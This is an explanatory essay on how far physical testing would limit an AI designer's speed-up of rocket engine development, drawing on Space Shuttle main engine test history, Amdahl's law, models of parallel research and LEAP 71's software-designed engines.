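# Physical testing as a limit on how fast AI could develop rockets and spacecraft

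## What rocket and spacecraft tests are for

A rocket burns propellants it carries and moves by expelling the hot gas behind it. A spacecraft, such as a satellite, crew capsule or lander, is what has to keep working after the rocket has delivered it. Engineers develop both in rounds. In each round they design a piece of hardware, build it, test it, review the results and use what they learn in the next design. AI could make the design step very fast, which raises the question of how long a new rocket would still take if design took no time.

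According to Monk, a retired NASA engineer, full-scale development of the Space Shuttle's main engine began in April 1972, and the engine first flew in April 1981. Those nine years included much more than design work.

As an extreme case, we can assume a superhuman designer, meaning an AI system that designs and analyses hardware better and much faster than the best human teams. This is not a forecast, and it covers only design and analysis. Such a system could study every available test record and produce drawings in hours, but people or machines would still have to cast the metal, weld it and fill the tanks. The assumption doesn't add test stands or faster machine tools, and it doesn't give the designer facts that nobody has measured. If no one knows how a certain alloy cracks in hot hydrogen, the designer has to work it out from physics or wait for a test.

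### The parts

The Shuttle's main engine is a good example for learning the parts of a rocket engine because its history is well documented. Van Hooser (2011), in *Space Shuttle Main Engine*, gives its size as 14 feet by 7.5 feet (about 4.3 by 2.3 metres) and its weight as 7,748 pounds (3.5 tonnes). At full power it produced thrust of about 66 times its own weight. Hydrogen and oxygen burned in its combustion chamber at nearly 3,000 pounds per square inch, about 200 times air pressure at sea level, and the gas left through a bell-shaped nozzle.

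Hopson (2010), who managed the engine project for years, explains in *STS Recordation Oral History Project* that whatever enters the main chamber must arrive at a higher pressure than the chamber's own. Tanks strong enough to supply that pressure would be far too heavy to fly, so the tanks stay at low pressure and a turbopump, which is a pump and a turbine on one shaft, raises the pressure of the propellant. In the Shuttle engine, the gas that spun the turbines came from preburners, small chambers that burn part of the propellant first. The gas then flowed into the main chamber to finish burning. One end of the fuel pump's shaft was near liquid hydrogen at about minus 250 degrees Celsius, while hot gas blew on the other.

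A stage is a set of tanks, engines, plumbing and structure that flies as one unit. The lowest stage, the booster, lifts the vehicle off the pad, and an upper stage carries the payload to orbit. Anything that must return from orbit also needs a heat shield, an outer layer that keeps the structure cool as the vehicle enters the atmosphere at nearly eight kilometres a second. Some heat shields are designed to char and wear away, while others must survive to fly again.

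### Development, qualification and acceptance

In a hot-fire test, engineers run a rocket engine on a test stand with its real propellants. In a static fire, they run the engines of a complete stage while the stand holds it down. These terms describe what happens on the stand. *Liquid Rocket Engine Testing* (Rahman, 2005), a short course by an engineer at NASA's Stennis Space Center, instead divides tests into three kinds by purpose.

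Engineers run development tests to improve a design while it can still change, and to find faults early enough to correct them before formal qualification begins. Rahman's reasons for running them include trying a new concept, checking a design change, and working out the procedures for later tests. He also lists problems that turn up after qualification, so development testing sometimes continues past its scheduled end. Murphy, Thomas and colleagues (2023) do not strictly require development tests in *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines*, a standard they wrote for the US Space Force, but they expect them and warn that a programme without them will probably see more failures in qualification.

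A qualification test, which many engineers call a certification test, shows that a finished design meets its requirements with margin, meaning it can handle more than the worst conditions expected in service. By Rahman's definition, the test also covers the manufacturing process and the planned acceptance tests. For that reason, Murphy and colleagues want qualification engines to be made with the same materials, tooling and processes as the flight engines, by workers of the same competence. Often they are the first engines off the production line. Qualification therefore can't start until the factory is running, even if the design is perfect.

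Engineers run the acceptance test last, on every unit. They stress the hardware just enough to reveal hidden faults in its parts, materials and workmanship, such as an unsound weld or bearing, that design drawings can't show. They can do some of this on a bench, one component at a time, but Rahman cautions that a bench may not reproduce conditions inside the engine, and that many components need a hot-fire test before they fly.

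In practice, the types of test can overlap. Murphy and colleagues let a late development engine count towards verifying the design if it is structurally and functionally equivalent to the flight engine. One firing can also serve several objectives, as long as they do not conflict.

All three kinds of test share a principle that engineers call "test like you fly", which means running flight-like hardware under flight-like conditions, including the worst expected, so that nothing happens for the first time in flight. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines*, a summary of the 2017 edition of the Space Force standard, pairs it with a converse, "fly as you test", which means operators keep each flight within the range that ground tests have covered. Engineers cannot always follow the first principle. No test stand can reproduce the acceleration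 of flight, for example. Where engineers cannot test or simulate a condition on the ground, they may have to build in extra margin instead.

### One engine from component to flight

Rahman describes a typical order of tests. Engineers first test subscale components, which are small versions of pumps, preburners and thrust chambers, and then the same components at full size. Next they test a "battleship" engine, a heavy ground version that puts the parts together for the first time. Development firings of the flight engine follow, then its qualification and acceptance tests, and finally the same tests for the whole stage. Data from each step inform the next, and an early failure destroys much less than a late one.

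Murphy and colleagues argue that engine tests are still needed, however much component testing comes first. The components affect one another so strongly and non-linearly that engineers can neither predict all of the engine's behaviour nor reproduce it by testing the parts separately.

The Shuttle engine followed this order at first. According to *Space Transportation System*, the Shuttle volume of the Historic American Engineering Record (HAER), Rocketdyne built a full-scale prototype thrust chamber with its own money and fired it near Reno, Nevada, in late 1970 and early 1971. NASA picked Rocketdyne in July 1971. A losing bidder, Pratt & Whitney, protested, and the contract was on hold until federal auditors ruled for Rocketdyne at the end of March 1972. This delay of about eight months had nothing to do with design or testing. The California stands for component tests had been idle since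 1968, and getting them ready ran late and over budget. On 15 April 1974, engineers there fired a preburner assembly for 34 seconds.

NASA had planned to bring every component to a certain maturity before putting it into an engine, but components arrived late and the test facilities themselves failed. In 27 months the oxygen turbopumps ran 24 times on their own stand, for a total of 161 seconds, and the fuel turbopumps ran 27 times, for 111 seconds. Rahman's course helps explain these problems. A stand for a single component has to imitate the rest of the engine, with its high pressures, high flow rates and very fast controls, so it can be more complicated than a stand for the engine itself. The programme gave up on testing each component separately and used whole engines as the test bed. NASA's project manager, J.R. Thompson, later called this approach very satisfactory.

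The first complete engine went to Stennis in the spring of 1975. It was larger and heavier than a flight engine, with a shortened nozzle and a laboratory computer in place of its controller. *A Defining Era*, NASA's account of the Stennis campaign, dates the first test to 19 May. That test stopped short of full ignition, which came in late June. By February 1976, HAER reports, an engine had reached a steady half of its rated thrust in a 3.38-second test. NASA approved the engine for production after a design review that September, but no development engine fired at its full rated thrust until early 1977.

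Engineers then tested the stage as a whole. The Shuttle had no ordinary stage, because its main engines were on the orbiter and drew propellant from a separate tank, so engineers mounted three engines with a Shuttle tank and a mock orbiter and fired them together 18 times between 1978 and 1981. The Shuttle first flew on 12 April 1981, with two astronauts aboard and no earlier uncrewed flight, so all the evidence that it would work had to come from ground tests. Other developers have divided testing differently between ground and flight. SpaceX does this most openly, flying unfinished Starship vehicles as development tests.

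Upper stages and spacecraft work in a vacuum, so they also need tests that simulate those conditions. Rahman describes a NASA chamber at Plum Brook Station in Ohio where engineers can fire a full-scale upper stage at simulated high altitude. They can also leave a spacecraft there for long periods in near-vacuum and cold, under simulated solar heating. These long exposures take up more calendar time than a firing of a few minutes.

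### Count, cadence and campaign length

A test campaign is a planned series of tests on one design or one piece of hardware. The amount of testing in a campaign can mean the number of tests (the count), the number completed per week, month or year (the cadence), or the calendar time from the first test to the last (the length).

If the stands are never idle and no test has to wait for the result of another, a campaign's length in weeks is the number of tests divided by the number run each week. A hundred firings at two a week take 50 weeks, or 25 with a second stand working at the same rate. The number of tests alone doesn't determine how long a campaign takes, so Rahman's figure of 726 firings before the Shuttle engine first flew would fit two years of testing at seven a week, or ten years at a slower rate.

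NASA reports 27 tests at Stennis between May and December 1975, fewer than one a week, and then more than 100 a year for the next five years, or about two a week. By the end of 1980, after about five and a half years, the engines there had fired for a little over 28 hours in total, or roughly one hour in every 1,750. Engineers spent the rest of the time building engines, installing and inspecting them, waiting for parts, and working out what had gone wrong. A superhuman designer could take over the last of these jobs almost entirely. How much time that would save depends on how large a share of the work it was, which can't be determined from the firing totals.

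A test program can also take longer even when the number of tests is rising at a healthy rate. In March 1976 engineers found that the rotor of the fuel turbopump was whirling violently enough to wreck its bearings, and according to HAER the problem held the first engine at low power for almost a year. Firings continued, and by the end of March 1977 the Stennis teams had made more than 150. These totaled only about an hour, an average of some 23 seconds each, compared with 500 seconds for a full-duration firing. The number of firings therefore made the engine look further along than it was.

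A better designer might well reduce the number of tests needed, but how often tests can be run depends on stands, crews, propellant and spare engines. How long the testing takes depends largely on how many tests have to wait for a repair or redesign that an earlier test made necessary.

### Two views of the pace

On one view, testing limits how fast rockets and spacecraft can be developed, so a faster designer would mostly wait for test results. Rahman and Hebert (2005), both at Stennis, warn that managers who delay test planning endanger a programme's reliability targets and milestones. Murphy and colleagues, who think highly of modelling, still write that "there is no substitute for test".

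The other view is that most firings are needed only because engineers don't understand the machine well enough beforehand, and that better thinking would make them unnecessary. Supporters of this view can cite Murphy and colleagues too, who note that several recent engine programmes used fewer tests than their predecessors with no rise in flight failures, and who partly credit better analysis. On this view, a superhuman designer would take that trend much further.

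## How much time is saved when design becomes almost instant

If each round begins when the last one ends, the time a programme takes is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of one round:

total time = number of rounds × (design + build + test + review)

A superhuman designer would mainly shorten design and review, which are mostly thinking. The time saved therefore depends on how much of each round thinking used to take, and on whether better thinking also reduces the number of rounds.

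### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a team needs ten rounds of 120 days each, or 1,200 days in total, and spends 50 days of each round thinking, 40 building and 30 testing. If an AI system does the thinking 100 times faster, the 50 days shrink to half a day and the round to 70.5 days. Ten rounds then take 705 days, so the programme goes about 1.7 times as fast.

Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a computation that they can share, so the rest soon takes up nearly all of the time. If f is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is the factor by which it gets faster, then

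overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the example f is 50/120, or about 0.42, and s is 100, which gives 1.70. Instant thinking would raise this only to 1.71. The same formula gives these results for other shares:

| Share of the round spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 42% (the example) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
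| 75% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

Making design 100 times faster speeds up development little more than making it 10 times faster, unless design takes up most of each design-and-test cycle.

Only the days when work on the hardware is held up for a drawing or a decision count towards f, so it's easy to overestimate. Engineers on a large programme may spend most of their paid hours on design and analysis, but much of that work happens while other people are machining parts or preparing a test stand. If a team already designs its next engine while the current one is being built, faster design will save less time than the hours spent on design suggest.

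If the same designer also needs only four rounds instead of ten, perhaps because it makes better use of old test records, the programme takes four rounds of 70.5 days, or 282 days. That is about 4.3 times as fast as the original 1,200 days. Fewer rounds account for a factor of 2.5 and faster thinking for 1.7, so the number of rounds matters more in this example. With ten rounds, faster thinking alone could never make the programme more than 1.71 times as fast. A designer that got everything right in a single round would finish in 70.5 days, 17 times as fast as the original.

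### Why rounds can't all run at once

If each firing needs the result of the one before, a programme can't save time by paying for more test stands and running its rounds in parallel. The number of steps that must happen in sequence is the programme's serial depth, and it sets a minimum duration whatever the budget.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, has built this limit into a model of technological progress. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. Adding more engineers, however many, won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, and the factory will probably need several rounds of this to get much better.

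The usual growth models leave this out. In those models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Trammell finds this implausible because two teams that do the same research produce hardly more than one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. He calls the means of doing so "parallelization technology", and in his model the scarcer of two things sets the pace:

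effective research effort = the smaller of (research inputs, ability to use them in parallel)

A superhuman designer would greatly increase research inputs. Rocket developers' ability to use those inputs in parallel depends on simulation as well as the test site, because a good enough simulator lets engineers try many changes at once instead of one after another on the real machine. Trammell makes the same point in his factory example.

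Repeating a test is worth more in rocketry than repeating research is in Trammell's model. Firing a second copy of an engine shows how much units vary, which matters a great deal in qualification, but it reveals little about what the next design should be.

Rocket designers can't avoid testing in sequence by trying every possibility at once, because there are too many possibilities. Trammell considers this problem for AI research, where a model with ten trillion parameters would have at least 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings. Storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. The numbers are smaller for rockets, but twenty yes-or-no choices about an engine still give more than a million combinations, and a programme can afford to build perhaps a handful of them.

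Testing even a handful of versions in parallel can save a lot of time. If engineers are unsure about the injector (the part that sprays propellant into the chamber), they can build five versions and fire them all in the same week. This works less well for unexpected faults, because nobody will have prepared a second version. An early failure can also end a test before later parts of the design have been tried, an effect called masking. A superhuman designer might foresee more faults and prepare for them in parallel, but testing would still reveal the ones it missed one after another.

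Trammell's main interest is in what happens when AI systems take over AI research, so that each improvement in AI provides more and better researchers. He describes three cases, which differ in how quickly the ability to work in parallel improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, progress accelerates explosively, just as the usual models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
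- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

He doesn't claim to know which case is real. The model shows that the outcome depends partly on a quantity researchers have barely studied, but it doesn't prove that limits on parallel work will prevent or even delay an explosion. He suggests measuring the quantity by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, and seeing at what size the extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work. He also thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit in the past.

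The three cases apply only loosely to rockets, because a better rocket engine doesn't add to the supply of engine designers. The model's smaller-of-two rule does carry over. Once a programme is waiting for its tests, more design effort adds nothing until someone finds a way to run more tests at once or do without some of them. Trammell doesn't regard this as a hard physical limit either, since better tools, including better robots, might one day let people redesign and rebuild the factory much more quickly. He also lists ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers, including better judgement about what to try. In the worked example, better judgement would mean fewer rounds.

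### How far thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law takes the number of tests as given, but extra thinking might replace some of them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity between thinking and testing were zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and extra thinking alone would achieve nothing. Between zero and one, extra thinking helps, but only up to a ceiling set by the amount of testing. At one or above, there is no ceiling, and enough thinking could make up for a severe shortage of tests.

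Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out how high the ceiling would be in AI research, where an experiment uses computing power instead of a rocket engine. The calculation rests on a standard formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is the supply of computing power for experiments and L is the amount of thinking. The weight α is set at one half, and ρ is another way of writing the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative and L grows without limit, the L term shrinks to nothing, so Y can't rise above a fixed multiple of K. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ:

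| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |

Published estimates for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. Forethought argues that the ceiling for AI research is higher than most of these. The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so extrapolating them to a millionfold increase in thinking is very risky. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Over longer periods, firms reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful, which weakens the bottleneck. More efficient algorithms also let the same computers run more experiments, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. The note, which its author calls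 rough, gives −0.2 to 0 as the most likely range for ρ in AI research.

The point about smarter workers applies to rockets too, because a better engineer can choose a better test. The point about experiments that use fewer resources applies much less. An improved algorithm can let a computer run twice as many experiments overnight, but it doesn't provide more engines to test. Forethought notes that a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Rocket developers can test subscale components, but they must still test the whole engine because, as Murphy and colleagues point out, its parts interact. This suggests a lower elasticity for rocket development than for AI research. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate, so it would be rash to put a number on the ceiling.

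### Faster coding, fewer extra releases

Researchers have measured what happens when AI speeds up an early stage of software development. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using AI tools with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that carry out a whole task alone.

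Developers who adopted all of these tools produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of related changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort at the next stage. With that value, Forethought's formula would give a ceiling of only about 1.3 times the original pace, though the comparison is rough because the coding study uses a model with several layers.

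These results are observational, not from a randomised trial, and the researchers could judge the quality of the software only indirectly. They also warn that their figures may not apply to other fields. Applying them to rockets calls for further caution because the bottleneck they found is people reading and approving code. Better AI may take over much of that work too, but not the work of building and firing an engine. The study is good evidence that a large gain at one stage can become a small gain by the end of the process, but it doesn't estimate how small the gain would be in rocketry.

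### Engines designed by software

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, has nearly removed design time from engine development. Josefine Lissner and Lin Kayser founded it in 2023. Their software, Noyron, generates an engine's full geometry from inputs such as the propellants, thrust and chamber pressure. In February 2026 Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media that Noyron, unlike a chatbot, works from physics and rules programmed by people, and that the same inputs always produce the same design. Its judgement is therefore far below that of a superhuman designer, but it is fast enough to show which parts of development still take time when design is almost instant.

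The best account of a LEAP 71 test is TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test*, by a reporter who watched the first one on 14 June 2024 at Westcott in England. It reports that Lissner could generate a model in about an hour on a laptop without a fan. Two weeks before manufacturing, the company changed the propellants from alcohol and nitrous oxide to kerosene and liquid oxygen. Engineers normally choose propellants at the very start because so much else depends on them, but Noyron produced a new design. Printing started two weeks after the model was finished. A firm in Munich printed the engine in a copper alloy, and a team at the University of Sheffield machined it. The engine had a thrust of 5 kilonewtons (kN), enough to hold up about half a tonne.

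On the day of the test, preparing the engine took far longer than firing it. The engineers met at 9.30 am and had to stop by 6 pm because of noise limits. They cleaned cutting fluid and metal chips out of the engine, then fitted sensors and connected the pipes. In the afternoon they blew nitrogen through the cooling channels, some of them only 0.8 millimetres wide. The flow was 13% below target because the channels resisted the gas more than Noyron had predicted, and the engineers suspected that the printed walls were rough. A second attempt came within about 2% of the target. The first firing, after 4.30 pm, lasted 3.5 seconds, and the second, a few minutes before the curfew, lasted 12 seconds.

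The engine survived both firings undamaged, a successful first test of the design. Airborne Engineering, which runs the test site, also reports that the engine ran at 5 kN in a long burn. However, the tests revealed an error in how the software accounted for printed copper, and LEAP 71 changed how Noyron shapes its cooling channels.

The company returned to Westcott in December 2024 and fired four engines in four days. One was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along a central spike instead of through a bell. Aerospikes can work efficiently at any air pressure, but the spike sits in hot gas and is hard to cool. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine* reports that the engine fired at the first attempt but ran hotter than intended. The company decided not to risk another run and planned to cut the engine open for inspection. By the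 time of the article, Noyron had already generated revised versions of all four engines, long before anyone could fire them.

About 18 months after its first test, LEAP 71 fired two 20 kN engines that burned methane and liquid oxygen. According to company figures in 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, less than three weeks passed between the first specifications and ignition. The bell-nozzle engine ran stably, with a combustion efficiency above 93%. The aerospike reached its full chamber pressure, but start-up problems limited it to one burn. LEAP 71 says it has averaged roughly one engine test a month since it began testing.

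Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media that the company tested a completely new engine every four weeks and that "each one worked". That's fair if "worked" means that the engine lit and produced thrust. But two of the aerospikes stopped after one burn because of problems that would have to be fixed before either could fly. The figures for how often the company tested engines and how long development took are its own, and it hasn't published a full list of firings and faults to check them against.

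If these figures are right, one round for a small printed engine takes about three or four weeks when design takes hours. That is much less than the 70.5 days in the worked example, and much of the saving comes from 3D printing, which makes in one piece what would otherwise be many machined parts. Nikon SLM Solutions, a printer manufacturer, reports that it printed one LEAP 71 component in four days. Making Noyron 100 times faster would save almost no more time, because design already takes only hours.

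The wait for a test stand can be much longer than the round itself. Engineers at Westcott told TCT Magazine of engines that took two months to develop and then waited up to 18 months for a test. These anecdotes describe the worst cases. With an 18-month wait, eliminating the two months of development would shorten the 20-month total by only a tenth. LEAP 71 began booking a commercial stand for itself after its customers' tests were repeatedly delayed. In an interview for Payload's *Can Computers and Russian Engineers Build A Reusable Rocket in Dubai?*, Kayser called access to test locations the company's biggest challenge and "the critical path for almost every new space startup".

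Payload also compares LEAP 71's plans with those of two established rocket companies. Relativity Space began work on a methane engine no earlier than 2021 and fired it in late 2023. Rocket Lab announced its own methane engine in 2021 and fired it in 2024. LEAP 71 hoped to fire a larger engine in about half the time. That would be a speed-up of about two, which is much closer to the 1.7 in the worked example than to the enormous speed-up in design. It also covers only the time to a first firing, and most of the testing comes after that.

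The larger engine is a 200 kN aerospike for the upper stage of a reusable rocket. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* gives the companies' figure of 289 hours, or 12 days, for a continuous print that succeeded at the first attempt. Aspire Space (2026), which is developing the rocket, announced the finished engine on 14 March 2026 and scheduled its first firing for later in the year. Payload had earlier reported a third-quarter target. The trade press doesn't appear to have reported a firing by early October, almost seven months after the announcement. The reason isn't public. It could be money or the test stand as easily as the engine, but it is very unlikely to be slow design.

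LEAP 71 aims to fire a 2,000 kN engine, somewhat less powerful than the Shuttle's, in 2029. All of the engine's propellant passes through preburners. Kayser told TCT Magazine that a conventional company with a four-year target for such an engine would have to start drawing it at once. LEAP 71 can leave the design until late and use everything it learns from smaller engines in the meantime. Fast design spares the company from redoing years of drawings when a test proves an assumption wrong, but the company still plans to spend the years until 2029 testing.

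Turbopumps may be the main reason for such a long schedule. Published accounts of the engines LEAP 71 has fired describe chambers, injectors and nozzles, but don't mention pumps. Kayser told 3D ADEPT Media that the hardest part is turning a computer model into hardware that can be tested, especially in turbomachinery. He said that seals, metal fatigue and the rapid changes during start-up and shutdown all need practical testing. The Shuttle engine's designers also had much of their trouble with turbopumps.

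The company also makes each engine different from the last because it wants data that will improve Noyron across many designs. This seems to be partly working. Lissner says that Noyron now gets small kerosene engines right the first time and is close to doing so for methane, whose density changes greatly with temperature and pressure. If she is right, later engines of a familiar kind will need fewer rounds of testing, though each new propellant or type of engine will still need some of its own. But firing many different engines briefly provides little evidence about how long any one of them would last.

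However quickly engineers can design an engine, they have to fire the same design many times. The Exploration Company (2026), a European spacecraft builder, fired its Huracan engine 26 times in a seven-week campaign on Airborne Engineering's stands. The firings totalled 375 seconds, and the longest lasted 53 seconds. Getting from assembly in Bordeaux to the first cold-flow tests in England took less than four weeks. The company also seems to see a use for faster design, since *TEC partners with LEAP71 to speed up next-generation rocket engine design* (2026) announces a five-year licence for Noyron. But at Huracan's rate, the 726 firings that came before the Shuttle engine's first flight would take nearly four years, even if every drawing were ready on the first day.

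## Engine firings: how many, how long and what they found

The Shuttle engine's 726 firings before its first flight are a mid-range total for a large engine. Rahman lists many other campaigns, mostly from two surveys that J. Emdee published in 2001, and the table gives a selection. The years shown for each programme run from its start to qualification, so they include design work before the first firing.

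| Engine and its use | Years | Engines fired | Firings | Seconds of firing | Flight success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-1, Saturn V first stage | 8 | 56 | 2,805 | 252,958 | 100% |
| J-2, Saturn V upper stages | 6 | 38 | 1,730 | 120,000 | 97.7% |
| Space Shuttle main engine | 9 | 20 or more | 726 | 110,253 | 99.7% |
| LE-7, Japan's H-II | 11 | 14 | 282 | 15,639 | 88% |
| Vulcain, Europe's Ariane 5 | 10 | 14 or more | 278 | 87,000 | 100% |
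| RS-68, Delta IV | 5 to 6 | not given | 188 | about 19,500 | not given |
| RL10B-2, Delta upper stages | 3 | 4 | 155 | 15,649 | 50% |
| RD-180, Atlas III | 3 | 11 or more | 95 | 15,574 | 100% |

These totals aren't strictly comparable. The F-1 figure includes production firings, because Emdee lacked the information to separate them, and the Shuttle figure includes production firings up to the first flight. The F-1 team also had to deal with combustion instability, in which pressure waves build up inside the chamber and can wreck the engine. Rahman marked the RS-68 figures as unfinished.

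In these figures, programmes with more firings did not consistently take longer. Rahman also lists two large Soviet engines, the RD-171 and the RD-0120. Those two and four other large booster engines (the F-1, the Shuttle engine, Vulcain and the LE-7) each took between 8 and 11 years, though their firings ranged from about 275 for the RD-171 to 2,805 for the F-1. The F-1 programme ran ten times as many firings as the Vulcain programme and took two years less to reach qualification. The RS-68 programme was short and had few firings, but the Vulcain and LE-7 programmes were long despite having few.

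### The time between firings

The time engines spend firing hardly limits the pace of development. The Shuttle engine's 110,253 seconds of firing equal about 31 hours, or 0.06% of the time between its first test and its first flight. The rest of that time passed between firings, which averaged more than three days apart on any one Shuttle stand. The F-1's total firing time is also short, at less than three days.

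Preparing the engine takes up part of each gap. Biggs (1992), who was Rocketdyne's project engineer, describes the routine in *Space Shuttle Main Engine, The First Ten Years*. Crews blew dry nitrogen through the oxygen side of the engine to remove moisture. They used dry helium on the hydrogen side because liquid hydrogen is cold enough to freeze air solid. They then ran small flows of both propellants through the engine for an hour or more to chill the pumps. According to NASA, the tanks on the Stennis stands couldn't hold enough propellant for a full-length firing, so crews refilled them from barges while the engine ran.

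Most of the remaining time is spent on work after a firing. Reading the data, working out what went wrong, designing a new part and choosing the next test are thinking. Draining and drying the engine, making the new part, fitting it, checking for leaks and preparing the stand are physical work. Inspection involves both, because somebody has to take a pump apart before a human or an AI can judge the condition of its bearings.

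An account by Harry Johnstone, who directed the first firings of the Saturn V's first stage, shows how much these gaps can vary. It appears in *Rocket Engines*, a web page of the Aircraft Engine Historical Society. The stage reached its stand in Alabama on 1 March 1965 without its engines. The crew tested the structure with hydraulic jacks, hung protective curtains between the engine positions, and connected the wiring and instruments. They fired one engine on 9 April, about 40 days after installing the stage. An observer mistook its black smoke for a fire and stopped the test.

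Two and a half hours later the crew fired the engine again. A safety circuit wrongly indicated that a valve had closed and stopped the engine. In an inspection afterwards, the crew found that four of the eight bolts fastening the engine to the stage had broken because they were made of the wrong material. Johnstone thought that one more broken bolt might have let the engine fall off. A crew can repeat a firing within hours if nothing has to change, but this crew might have lost the stage if they had skipped the inspection to keep up that pace.

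The RS-68 programme also managed short gaps between firings, with two test teams, one in California and one in Mississippi, completing three in less than 48 hours, according to SpaceNews. The programme manager credited a smoother flow of testing, evaluating results and preparing the next test, so part of the improvement came from faster review. At three firings every 48 hours, all 188 would have taken about four months, but Boeing cited the three firings as a sign of how aggressive the programme had become, not as its normal pace.

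### What firing the Shuttle engine exposed

Before engineers could test the Shuttle engine properly, they had to learn how to start it. Five years of analysis had given them sophisticated computer models of the five-second start. When the fuel valve opens, liquid hydrogen meets warm metal and expands so fast that it briefly pushes the flow backwards, and the pressure then rises and falls about twice a second. Meanwhile, liquid oxygen has to fill the lines to the two preburners and the main chamber in the right order, a tenth of a second apart. If oxygen reaches the main chamber too early, the hydrogen pump is still too slow, and the excess oxygen burns the engine. If it arrives too late, the oxygen pump can speed up until it destroys itself.

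The team knew from its models how sensitive the engine would be, so it extended the start tests in small steps. Biggs reports that the team needed 19 tests, 23 weeks and eight replacement turbopumps to get two seconds into the start sequence. It took another 18 tests, 12 weeks and five turbopumps for the engine to briefly reach its minimum power. More test stands would not have helped much, because the team had to get the first two seconds working before it could try the third.

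The difficulty also hid any problems that occurred later in a firing. The engine first ran stably on 8 March 1976, and engineers discovered the fuel turbopump's whirl only days later. Van Hooser counts 95 tests before an engine reached its full rated power.

With a better model, the team could probably have got the engine through its start in far fewer than 37 tests, but that model would have had to account for small deviations in the hardware. In an accident on 3 October 1978, a fuel pump was slightly harder to turn than usual, and a valve stood 2% further open than its sensor indicated. These unrelated deviations together burned out the engine's turbines. A designer can leave room for such errors only after learning how large they are in real hardware. The team settled the final start sequence at the end of that year, more than three years after the first test.

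Engineers also spent a long time searching for the causes of failures in the high-pressure oxygen turbopump, which caught fire or exploded four times between March 1977 and July 1980. Biggs explains that engineers dread this kind of failure because a fire in high-pressure oxygen burns the metal too, often leaving nothing of the part that failed first.

The fire on 24 March 1977 began near a seal that helped keep the pump's oxygen away from the hydrogen-rich gas driving the turbine. The engineers thought of several ways the seal might have failed but couldn't tell from the remains which was right. They took precautions against all of them, added nine automatic shutdown limits and began firing again after about a month. Over the next three months they ran 25 tests on two engines, and the new limits stopped 12, sometimes because of a false reading. The tests also reproduced two of the suspected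 failures, and in one case observers saw sparks coming from a drain line. On 25 July the team fitted a different type of seal as a temporary measure, and it worked so well that they kept it.

Finding and fixing this fault therefore took four months, and Biggs describes only the first as a month of deliberation. Instant thinking would have saved most of that month. It would have shortened the other three only if a better analyst could have chosen the new seal without the evidence from those 25 tests. That's possible, since the seal that worked was not unusual. But if two causes would leave the same traces, even a perfect analyst would need another measurement to tell them apart.

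The later explosions had different causes. A sensor that engineers had put inside the pump to study it almost certainly caused the one in July 1978. In July 1980, one set of pressure sensors lost power, and then a tiny fitting came loose and made the other set read too high. The controller throttled the engine back, which cooled the turbine gas so much that the steam in it froze. The ice pushed the pump's rotor out of position until it rubbed and caught fire. Someone might have predicted that sequence, but only by looking for it among a vast number of other combinations of small failures.

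The nozzle failures of 1979 are the best evidence of what analysis could and couldn't do. On 14 May, a fuel pipe near the end of the nozzle broke as the engine was shutting down. Biggs reports that the structural analysis had given the pipe a safety factor of more than two and an unlimited fatigue life. Engineers had film of the nozzle flexing during the test, so they bent a nozzle by the same amount in a laboratory and found the stresses harmless. They concluded that the metal and the calculation were sound but the loads fed into the calculation were wrong.

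Firing resumed after eight days, with strain gauges added to the pipes. Over the next six months, the team gathered data from 41 tests on nine engines. Under the same conditions in which the pipe had broken, the gauges recorded a short shock much stronger than predicted. A fatigue model based on these measurements estimated the broken nozzle's life at 48 tests, close to the 46 after which it had failed. The team could keep firing other engines throughout, as long as they retired each nozzle early enough.

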